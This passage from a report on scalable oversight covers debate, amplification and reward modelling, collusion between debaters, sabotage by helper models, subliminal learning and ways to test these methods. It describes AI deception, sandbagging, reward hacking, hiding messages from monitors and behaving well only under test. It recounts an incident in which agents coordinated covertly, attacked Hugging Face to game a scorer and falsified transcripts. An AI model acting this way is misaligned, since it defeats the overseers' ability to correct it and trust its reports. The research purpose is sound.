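The defenders are right that debate requires less of its models than the other methods do. A model that aims only to win, and would lie to do so, isn't aligned, but it makes a good critic in a debate because it will report the hidden tests if doing so helps it win. The same model would be dangerous as a reviewer in recursive reward modelling, because it would mislead the judge whenever a false review scored higher and no opponent could object.

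A critic may want the research agent's false report to succeed and be willing to give up reward for it. Such a critic will say nothing about the hidden tests, even if the rewards are perfectly opposed and it is perfectly able to find them. Those who criticise debate are right about this case. But training pushes the critic to speak, because it gets less reward when it stays silent. If it sometimes mentions the tests, even by chance, training will make it do so more often. It can stay silent throughout training only if it almost never raises that objection, which is why the exploration requirement is so important.

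A debater might also compete honestly throughout training and change its behaviour later. Exploration during training doesn't rule this out, because the model gives up no reward while it is being trained. Continuing the debates after training could reveal the change if the opponent hasn't changed in the same way, but it may well have if both debaters are copies of one model.

Debate needs only capable, competing models, provided that "competing" means they actually try to beat each other, in use as well as in training. Opposed rewards encourage this but don't guarantee it. A helper that acts strategically does not always make debate fail, since the method allows for strategic behaviour within the game, and a lone deceptive debater still faces an opponent with a strong incentive to expose it.

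Some defenders add that debate only has to produce a model trustworthy enough to help align its successor, so it doesn't have to work for arbitrarily powerful models. Critics object that nobody has a principled way to tell how capable the debaters can become before the method stops being safe.

### How much a single error can cost

The case for relying on a good reward alone is strongest when no single error matters much. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system answers a new kind of question badly, people score the bad answers and retrain it, and little is lost in the meantime. Christiano argues that in such situations finding a good reward is most of the problem, and inner alignment needs no separate solution.

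His formal version has three quantities. D is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes account of a mistake, and T is the total number of decisions. Compared with an aligned system, the goal is to keep the total loss below

a constant × D × k × √T

If T grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such limits for simple learning problems, but Christiano has only an informal argument that something similar should hold for neural networks.

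For example, suppose a research agent evaluates small training programmes, a wrong report wastes at most £10,000, and retraining takes account of each report by the time the agent has written 100 more. Even if the agent suddenly started getting every report wrong, the loss would be about £1 million before retraining began to correct it. A government that commissions thousands of such reports might accept that risk without knowing the agent's true goals.

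Training would still need a reward that identifies wrong reports, even when stakes are low. Christiano warns that a low-stakes world can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people can't understand what the AI is doing. His argument also assumes that the system sometimes acts at random to explore. A model that deliberately avoids certain strategies would break this assumption, so exploration is still required when stakes are low.

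The argument fails if one decision can do irreversible damage. Suppose the agent instead studies the safety of new AI models, and a single false report could lead a company to release a dangerous model. If 0.1% of the agent's reports are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 10,000 reports contain no error is about one in 22,000. A strategic agent could do more damage with the same error rate by reporting accurately on every model except a dangerous one. The agent might also use a single decision to interfere with its own retraining, which would prevent the later corrections that the low-stakes argument relies on.

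In such cases, developers need evidence about how the helpers will behave in rare and unfamiliar situations, which an average score from training doesn't provide. UK AISI suggests holding the debate before the system acts, over many candidate actions, so that a bad proposal can fail without doing harm. It expects this to reduce the danger from changes in behaviour after training but not remove it, because a single harmful action might still get through.

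## What happens when a helper model is misaligned or repeats the errors of others?

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling use one generation of models to train the next, so later models can inherit a helper's faults. The argument by induction that every agent in the chain will be aligned fails if errors build up from one generation to the next.

### How errors grow from one generation to the next

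As an illustration, suppose that each new model keeps a fraction a of the error rate it inherits and adds 2 percentage points of its own:

new error rate = a × old error rate + 2 points

The table starts from a helper that makes no errors.

| Generation | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10% | 15% |
| 10 | 4% | 20% | 52% |

If a is 0.5, the error rate settles at 4%. If a is above 1, one mistake in a helper causes more than one in its successor. For example, a reviewer that wrongly believes subgroup results need no correction will reward every research agent that searches through subgroups.

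A developer would struggle to tell early on whether the second or third column applies, because the two differ by only 1.3 points in the third generation, and checking 1,000 answers leaves a margin of error of about 1.5 points. So a chain's good performance over three generations is weak evidence of how it will perform over ten. The value of a may also rise over the generations, since people can correct fewer mistakes as the tasks get harder.

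### Overseeing a stronger model in steps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how likely such a chain is to hold. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a usually stronger opponent, called Houdini, that tries to get past it. Each model has a rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the ratings are G and H, the Guard wins with probability:

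1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They used four games:

- In Mafia, one player secretly eliminates the others, who discuss whom to suspect and vote to remove someone.
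- In Debate, two models argue for different answers, and the judge is the Guard.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini adds a hidden fault to a working program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at an imaginary company tries to escape from its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, a higher general rating improved a model's play as a Guard more than as a Houdini. In Backdoor Code, it improved play as a Houdini more. Stronger models there were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding their faults.

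Engels and colleagues then used these trends to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted Guard oversees a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the trusted Guard for the next one. For a final model rated 400 points above the first Guard, and with the best number of steps, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rate for Debate is close to the 50% that a judge would achieve by picking a side at random.

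Using more, smaller steps gives the Guard an easier opponent at each step, but every step has to succeed. The table below applies the formula to a gap of 800 points, assuming that each extra point of general rating adds one point to both game ratings.

| Number of steps | Success if a Guard beats an equally capable opponent 99% of the time | Success if it does so 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
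| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 78% | under 0.01% |

Nested oversight can extend an advantage that the Guard already has, but it can't create one. When the game favours the Guard, about five steps are best, because beyond that the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier opponents. When it doesn't, the Guard loses at least half the time at every step, however small, so splitting the gap into more steps makes failure more likely.

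Developers would also have to succeed repeatedly. If each round of nested oversight had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of seven rounds without a failure would be about 48%.

The success rates deserve little weight. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so a gap of 400 points is larger than any in the data, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. The formula also treats the steps as independent, though Engels and colleagues accept that errors could compound or shrink from one step to the next. The Houdinis were prompted to deceive but had not been trained to do it well.

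More importantly, the calculation leaves out what has to happen between the steps. It assumes that a model that loses to the Guard can serve as the next trusted Guard, but catching a model in a deception doesn't make it honest. Developers would still have to retrain it and show that the retraining had worked, and the games don't test whether they could do either.

### When helpers share the same blind spots

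Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how many errors a vote among them can correct. Recent measurements suggest that using models from different companies helps less than one might hope.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better and measured how often they were wrong on the same questions. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

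n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judgements from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. By the same formula, no number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent judges.

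(In these formulas ρ is a correlation, not the stability of an argument.)

The formula describes the uncertainty in the judges' average error rate and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on one set of questions, the enlarged panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a set of safety questions, the enlarged panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding a weak judge that makes unusual errors can help, but not if its vote overturns too many correct verdicts.

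A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

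Disagreement between helpers is a useful warning sign, but helpers that share an error won't disagree about it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about panels that score a model's work, where an error common to every panel member shifts the average score and leaves the spread unchanged. If three reviewers all overlook the selective reporting in the job-training report, the judge sees three favourable reviews and no reason to look further.

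Reviewers may also be lenient towards models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they in fact agree on 95%, their similarity is 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72. (Goel and colleagues' full measure also takes account of the models' confidence and of whether they choose the same wrong answer.)

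Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without seeing the correct ones. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

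They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. They don't claim to have found the cause. Hossain and colleagues' results for much newer models suggest the same trend, but they cover only a handful of leading models.

The most capable helper is often the one whose errors most resemble those of the model under review, which is a problem for scalable oversight. Goel and colleagues found that when a weaker model supplied the training answers for a stronger one, the stronger model usually improved more if the two had started out with different errors. Differences in accuracy explained part of this pattern, but part remained after they controlled for accuracy.

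### Traits that pass through training data

A helper can also pass on traits that don't appear in anything it writes. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
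3. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction about owls.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often answers that it is the owl.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Suppose that teacher and student both start from the weights θ, and that the teacher's trait comes from a change of size ε in some direction d. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by δ. The squared distance between the student and the teacher then changes by

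|δ|² − 2ε(δ · d)

If δ is small enough, the second term outweighs the first. The student then moves closer to the teacher whenever δ · d is positive, meaning that the change points at least partly in the direction of the trait. The student may therefore pick up the trait as a side effect of learning to produce similar numbers. The argument relies on a common starting point, which fits Cloud and colleagues' claim that teacher and student must share a base model. Later studies found some transfer between different models, but it was weak or came from data that still contained faint traces of the trait.

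Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student, trained under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals when given the same instruction, 13% when given no instruction, and 1% when given an instruction that called it Qwen.

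Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. They agree that training all of a student's weights on an ordinary amount of data has little effect. A student trained this way named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest possible add-on. But with enough additional data, a student with all its weights trained could acquire the preference too. They also found that several techniques for keeping a model close to its original state made the transfer stronger.

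*Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two later studies in which misalignment, rather than a harmless love of owls, passed from teacher to student in the same way. These results show that reading the training data, or filtering it with a model, can't guarantee that the data are safe. They don't establish how much would pass on in ordinary training, where a helper's output is one source among many and nobody has instructed the helper to be obsessed with anything.

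Iterated amplification comes close to the conditions of these experiments if each new model starts from the same base as the helpers whose combined answers it imitates. Recursive reward modelling may carry a similar risk, even though the new agent learns from scores and not from a helper's text. Feng and colleagues also studied a method in which the teacher writes nothing and only influences which pairs of existing answers, one preferred and one rejected, go into the student's training. The student could still acquire the teacher's preference. So a biased reviewer might pass on its bias through a pattern in its verdicts, even if each verdict looks reasonable.

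### Helpers that do damage on purpose

Blind spots and inherited preferences don't require any intent. A helper might also learn to work against the people it reports to.

A helper model could become misaligned through reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) linked reward hacking learned in production training to later actions resembling sabotage. The survey suggests that a model that finds many such shortcuts may learn to treat whoever scores its work as a separate problem from the work itself. This is a hypothesis, but it matters for oversight because developers also train helpers on imperfect rewards. A reviewer that learned to please its own judge with empty objections might carry that habit into more serious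 work.

Deliberate errors are harder to detect than accidental ones. Suppose one reviewer checks 10,000 reports and deliberately approves five bad ones, while an honest but less able reviewer misjudges 100. A developer who audits 200 of each reviewer's reports at random has about a 10% chance of finding any of the five deliberate errors but would expect to find two of the accidental ones, and so would choose the dishonest reviewer.

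The five reports could also be the most important. If the reviewer approves bad work on testing the next generation of models, its successor may face weaker tests, and the fault then persists after developers replace the reviewer.

### When models that should oppose each other cooperate

Debate is meant to deal with a dishonest model by giving another model a reason to expose it. Collusion would remove that protection.

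*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that help companies collude. The companies are few, they deal with each other repeatedly, each can see what the others do and punish a defector, outsiders monitor them poorly, and all of them gain from colluding. In one simulation the paper cites, pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating.

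Two debaters would meet most of these conditions, since they play many times, each sees the other's arguments, and the judge can't assess the work unaided. But debaters in a zero-sum game have no joint profit to share, unlike companies that fix prices and share the money they take from customers. In the toy game about the research report, the author who hides its tests gains one point only if the critic loses one. No agreement can give both of them a higher reward than honest play, however many times they play.

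The two models could collude if both have a goal besides the reward, such as getting a false report about the safety of their successors accepted. Suppose they swap roles after each debate and agree that the critic will always stay silent. Each then wins half the time, so they give up almost no reward over many debates. A critic could still break the agreement and gain a point instead of losing one. Both would then play honestly and score zero.

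Let b be the value to each model of every false report that the judge accepts, measured in points of reward. Let δ be how much a model cares about the next debate compared with the present one, from 0 to just under 1. Staying silent is then worthwhile for the critic if

b ≥ (1 − δ)(2 + δ) / (1 + δ)

For a model that gives weight only to the present debate (δ = 0), silence is worthwhile only if b is at least 2. A b of 0.83 is enough if δ is 0.5, and 0.015 is enough if δ is 0.99. If b is zero, silence never benefits the model. Repeated play therefore doesn't give the models a reason to collude, but it can make a very weak reason sufficient. Ordinary training scores each debate separately, so a model has no direct incentive to give weight to later debates, but it could come to do so anyway.

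Using one network for both debaters makes collusion easier. Two copies of a misaligned model probably have the same goals, which gives them the common interest that opposed rewards are supposed to remove. They may not need to communicate, since each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. If they do need to, they might be able to hide it, as Idowu and colleagues cite studies in which language models hid messages in ordinary text and an overseer couldn't detect them.

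Idowu and colleagues propose adapting several anti-cartel measures to AI agents in general. How well the measures would work in debate is therefore a matter of judgement.

| Measure | How it could apply to models that check each other | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Lower the reward of models caught colluding | Someone has to detect the collusion |
| Leniency | Reward the first model to report an agreement | False accusations may also pay |
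| Whistleblowers | Add a model whose only job is to report collusion | It may share the others' goals or blind spots |
| Limits on information | Collect statements simultaneously, with no shared memory | Debaters need to read and answer each other |
| New participants | Replace one model with an outsider | The outsider may be less capable |

In another simulation they cite, collusion between pricing programs fell towards zero as the penalty rose. But anyone can compare a price with the market average, while a judge who can't tell that the job-training report is misleading has nothing similar to compare the critic's silence with.

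Leniency would add little to debate, because a critic that exposes the author already wins. It could be more useful in task decomposition or recursive reward modelling, where a helper normally gains nothing by reporting another. An outside model seems the most promising addition to debate, because it does not share the debaters' weights. In Hossain and colleagues' figures, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, which suggests using a weaker model of another kind. However, a much weaker critic may miss the flaw or fail to defend its objection.

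### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Another common precaution is to keep models apart so that they can't coordinate. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that this can fail on a large scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A researcher from Redwood Research took part in the investigation.

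OpenAI was testing agents, each in its own closed environment, on computer-security tasks. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents looking for a way to cheat on these tasks noticed that a software store they all used kept traces of other agents' activity, and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Some agents took charge and assigned work to others. About 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

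The incident shows what can happen when models have a common interest and only separation prevents them from coordinating. Developers had left one channel open without realising that agents could use it to communicate. The incident isn't a test of debate, because nobody had rewarded these agents for opposing one another and many had the same aim.

Two details are more troubling for debate. The first is that some agents risked failing their own task to obtain information for the group, whereas opposed rewards only work on a model that pursues its own reward. But many of these agents had little to lose, because they were running out of time or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The second comes from Greenblatt (2026), a summary under the same title, which reports that the main participant was a single internal model and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the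 activity. That would fit the idea that copies cooperate easily, although the incident included no group of unrelated models for comparison.

The agents also learned to falsify parts of their transcripts, showing one command when they had run another. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always in small tests. It warns that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. All three oversight methods depend on such records, so if the research agent can change its run log, even an honest critic has no evidence to cite.

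### Which method each failure hits hardest

Task decomposition suffers most from shared blind spots, because it relies on asking several helpers the same question and doesn't reward a helper for noticing what the others missed. Debate does reward this, so training can gradually teach a critic to find errors that a copy of itself overlooked, provided that the critic sometimes finds them by chance and the judge recognises them. When developers add iterated amplification, task decomposition also has the most serious problems with inherited traits and with errors that grow over the generations, because each model learns to reproduce answers that the previous one helped to write. In recursive reward modelling, a helper's mistake has to change the judge's verdict before it can affect the next agent, although a biased pattern of verdicts may be enough to affect that agent.

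Recursive reward modelling is the most exposed to sabotage because a dishonest reviewer can influence the reward for everything the next agent learns, and that agent may then review its successor. In task decomposition, a false sub-answer spoils only the answers that depend on it.

Collusion does the most harm to debate, because only debate relies on helper models opposing each other. Two debaters that cooperate can leave the judge worse off than with no debate if the judge takes the critic's silence as evidence that the report is sound.

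## How can the assumptions be tested before a method is relied on?

A developer can test the assumptions behind these methods on work where somebody already knows the right verdict. Some tests check whether the task has the structure the method needs, and others check what happens when a helper model is dishonest. Good results are only indirect evidence about work that nobody can check, and a capable helper model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

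### Planting flaws and reversing answers

Researchers can test whether a judge and its helpers can locate a flaw by taking reports that experts have checked, putting one error in each and counting how many the judge finds. They should then repeat the test with longer reports. Suppose the judge finds 95% of the errors in reports with 1,000 lines of code, 85% with 5,000 lines and 60% with 25,000. The average is 80%, but the trend is a good reason not to trust the judge with 100,000 lines.

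Even if a method catches every planted error, researchers need to plant about 300 to rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

Since planted errors can differ from natural ones, researchers also need to estimate how many natural errors remain. They could borrow a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose critic A finds 30 errors in a report, critic B finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. B found half of A's errors, so B probably finds about half of all errors, which suggests a total of 40. Together they have found 35, so about five remain. If the critics tend to miss the same errors, however, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.

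Testing debate against obfuscated arguments requires a different kind of planted flaw, one that the researchers can locate but the debaters can't. In the factoring example, a simple way to create one is for researchers to multiply two large secret primes themselves. They then know exactly which step of the dishonest debater's argument is false, and can check whether the rules of the debate lead the judge to reject the argument even though neither debater can find that step. Success would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to other subjects, because a judge may find it easier to be suspicious of a search for factors than of a long argument about physics.

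Researchers can estimate an argument's stability by reversing the answer to each sub-claim in turn and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If 12 of 40 sub-claims would each overturn the conclusion alone, ρ is at least 12. With three rounds this sensitive, checking sub-claims at random would take about 5,200 runs for a 95% chance of catching a false claim. Researchers also have to reverse groups of answers, because several errors together can overturn a conclusion that no single error would. For example, if a conclusion depends on a majority of studies and 66 out of 99 support it, no single reversal would change it, but ρ is still about 4.

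If a person combines the sub-answers by judgement, testers can show one judge the full list of sub-answers and another judge the same list with some answers reversed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a related experiment, in which both debaters' models read an argument step by step and state how likely each step is to be true. Steps that leave both models unsure could indicate obfuscation.

Researchers can also test the assumptions by comparing verdicts on the parts with a verdict on the whole. UK AISI describes a hypothetical process, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on every path through them. M would need far too much computation on real tasks, and debate aims to reach the same answers with less. On small tasks, though, researchers could run something close to M and compare its verdict with the debate's and with that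 of experts who read the whole report. If debate and M disagree, the debaters are probably missing flaws or exploiting obfuscation. If debate and M agree but the experts disagree with both, better debaters won't help, because either the task doesn't split properly into small claims or the judge is wrong about those claims.

### Training some helpers to mislead

Researchers can test how much a method depends on honest helpers by training some helpers to mislead the judge. Instructing them to mislead is a weaker test, because a model may stop following the instruction during training if honesty earns more reward. Suppose the judge is right 60% of the time alone, 85% with an honest helper and 45% with a misleading one. If a randomly chosen share m of the helpers mislead, the judge's average accuracy is (85 − 40m)%, so help improves average accuracy as long as m is below 62.5%. But a strategic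 helper would choose when to mislead, so for an important question the developer should plan for 45% accuracy.

Debate makes part of this test easier. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) point out that a debater on the wrong side has to present misleading evidence even if the model is normally honest, which gives the judge realistic practice. UK AISI also wants researchers to create models that deliberately avoid good strategies during training, to find out whether proposed detection methods can catch this behaviour.

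Researchers can also repeat the evaluation with a helper from another model family. If the verdict changes, it depended on the helper, and they have to find out which helper was right. If the verdict stays the same, they learn less, because leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

The most direct test is to have experts check a random sample of the judge's verdicts in full, however long it takes. A random sample can easily miss a few deliberate errors, so the experts should also check cases where a mistake would be especially serious.

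For some work, no single expert can check the whole result. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate accuracy when experts can only say that certain answers are wrong. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that is always right never gives the answer that the expert ruled out, while a model that is always wrong gives it a third of the time. So

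accuracy = 1 − 3 × (share of the model's answers that experts ruled out)

If experts ruled out 10% of the model's answers, its accuracy is about 70%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 5.6 percentage points, twice what it would be if experts knew the right answers. The estimate is also too high if experts tend to rule out the most obviously wrong answer, because the model is less likely to have chosen it.

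### When a helper recognises the test

All of these tests assume that helpers behave the same way when the result matters. Suppose a helper recognises 80% of tests and never misleads the judge in those, but misleads the judge in 10% of the cases it treats as real. The researchers will then measure a rate of only 2%. Better judges and larger samples don't correct this, because the helper behaves differently in the tests it recognises.

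Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by taking them from real work and planting errors that resemble natural ones. UK AISI suggests looking for contexts in which the model would answer the same question differently, which could reveal a model that behaves well only under certain conditions. But a search may miss such a context even if one exists.

A model can also fail outside a test without having recognised that it was being tested. Irving gave an example in a 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Around 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that newer models probably generalise better, but he thinks developers rely on this too much.

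### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests a whole method of oversight, including the people who use it. The model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who later check the result. For example, people without medical training might try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading medical literature. When they are satisfied, doctors assess the advice. The researchers then improve the method and try again, until non-experts can get the model to give only sound advice on the first attempt without the doctors.

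Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic. People could talk to a model but not retrain it, and the experiment used questions with known answers instead of experts. One task used exam questions from many specialised subjects. The other used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and set a five-minute limit. Each task had five participants and 100 questions.

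With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. These results exclude one participant per task. The excluded participants had scored 84% and 89% without help, compared with 57% and 49% for the others, and had beaten the model's best result. Excluding them was reasonable because sandwiching requires people who lack knowledge or skills that the model has, but it left only four people per task.

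It also isn't clear that the remaining participants were overseeing the model, because the reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggests that they may often have deferred to it. A test of oversight therefore has to compare the method with accepting the model's answers. Suppose non-experts are right 50% of the time, experts 90% and non-experts with help 70%. The help has closed half the gap, but if the model alone is right 75% of the time, the non-experts would have done better to accept all its answers.

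Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse in these experiments than the better of the two did alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who want a model to build software but can't fully specify it or check whether it works. It measures success by how close their results come to those of expert supervision. This task is more realistic than answering multiple-choice questions, because the person who commissions the job-training report may not have decided whether "raises earnings" means in the first year or over a career.

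Sandwiching works only while experts are still better judges than the model. Once they aren't, researchers can create an artificial gap by limiting the judge's time or using a weaker model as the judge. They then have to assume that a method which helps an artificially weak judge will also help experts with work beyond their own ability.

### What a debater's average payoff reveals

Prover-estimator debate allows a test that doesn't require known answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose looking at the author's average payoff over many debates. With a stability limit of ρ and d rounds, an honest author that has stable arguments and can answer the sub-claims earns on average at least

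1 / ρ^(d + 1)

If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, this threshold is 1/256, or about 0.0039. Against a good enough critic, any author's average payoff is at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d + 1) + η

where η is a small allowance for the critic's errors. Suppose η is 1% of the threshold and the author earns 0.0038 on average. The author must then be right on at least 96% of questions. If its payoff is well below the threshold, it is giving wrong answers, or it lacks stable arguments for its right ones, and the developer shouldn't rely on it.

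This holds only if the critic is good enough. Against a weak critic, the author can also earn points from the critic's mistakes. If the author's payoff is well above the threshold, the developer can tell that the critic is weak, because even a perfect author couldn't earn that much against a good one. But an author that is right only 60% of the time might earn just enough from the critic's mistakes to reach the threshold. To check for this, the developer can stop training the author, train the critic further and see whether the author's payoff falls.

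The differences in payoff are also small. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.1 from one debate to the next, it takes about a million debates to distinguish an author that is right 95% of the time from one that is always right. A model would have to replace the human judge in nearly all of them, and the author can earn a high payoff by exploiting any systematic mistakes this model makes.

### A safety case for debate

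A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. It shows which tests a developer needs and what follows if a test fails. In 2025, UK AISI sketched a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and reset the data centre. A separate copy of the model discusses research with the staff but can't run code, and needs its own safety case. The argument about the agent rests on four claims:

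| Claim | What it assumes | Gaps that the sketch admits |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium | Efficient debaters exist, training can find them, and they haven't avoided better strategies | Nobody has a reliable way to show that the debaters explored enough |
| Near that equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong | Debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and M's answers are mostly true even after small errors | There is no evidence yet that real arguments are stable, and judges may make systematic mistakes |
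| The error rate stays low during use | Debates judge every answer and action, and retraining continues | The argument fails if one error can do great harm before retraining |
| A low error rate is tolerable | Sabotage takes several bad actions, and the agent can't take that many in one run | Subtle sabotage might build up over many runs |

The second claim depends on another helper model, which imitates the human judges and decides the debates. UK AISI warns that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Prover-estimator debate also doesn't stop an author from changing the meaning of a term between sub-claims. And an experienced researcher may know that a research plan is promising without having an argument that a debate could check.

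The sketch requires a mathematical proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M. Such a proof needs independent checking too, as the mistake in the first version of the prover-estimator theorem shows.

Tests that the agent can recognise are less of a problem under the third claim, because debates are used to judge all of the agent's work and there is no separate period of unsupervised use. The finished paper also has to pass several debates by a specially trained checker, although repeating the debate adds little if the checker misses the same flaw every time.

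For the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage takes five bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of five or more in one run is about 0.4%. But over 100 runs, the same error rate would allow 100 bad actions, and a strategic agent could save five of them for a single run in which it attempts sabotage. UK AISI relies on resetting the data centre to stop the agent from coordinating between runs, but concedes that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

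This is why the safety case covers only settings that tolerate single errors, and only factual questions about AI research rather than value judgements. UK AISI argues that a carefully isolated research agent could meet this condition and still do important work on making later systems safe. It also says that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", so the sketch is most useful as a list of what researchers would have to establish.

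### What AI companies do now

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. It also reports finding no literature on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research.

Companies probably use looser forms of AI feedback. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he believes they have for some time trained models partly on the models' critiques of their own work, though he hasn't worked at a company in that period and isn't certain. He expects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to train a model to have a generally good character, have models help to supervise themselves and one another, and monitor the results closely for bad behaviour.

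Compared with the safety case, this combination has more separate ways to catch a problem but no argument that sets a limit on how often the model will be wrong. Irving thinks it could work but calls it "very dicey". He says that no known oversight method definitely works at scale, and that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He also says that models' accuracy declines after a few turns of debate, so experiments with current models can't show how debate will work with models that can argue for hours.

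Optimists can point out that experiments have guided machine learning successfully for decades and that better models may also learn good behaviour more reliably. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies might be right. He mainly worries that their evidence comes from models that people can still supervise fairly well, and that behaviour may change once people can't. He gives the example of a Go program that trains only against a weak opponent of fixed strength, learns tricks that beat it, and then loses badly to a strong one.

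In 2026 Irving co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that plans to combine theory with experiments designed to reproduce problems expected in much stronger models. Resolution therefore stands to benefit from the view that the companies neglect theory. But it expects to prove only that a training method is safe under stated assumptions, not that a neural network is safe, and it says that even a formal proof would need experimental tests.

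### When a test fails

If the test shows that a conclusion depends on one fragile piece of mathematics or code, the developer can settle that piece with a formal proof instead of debating it. In the job-training example, a proof could establish that the code selects everyone over forty who enrolled, but not that these are the right people to study, because that depends on what the report is for.

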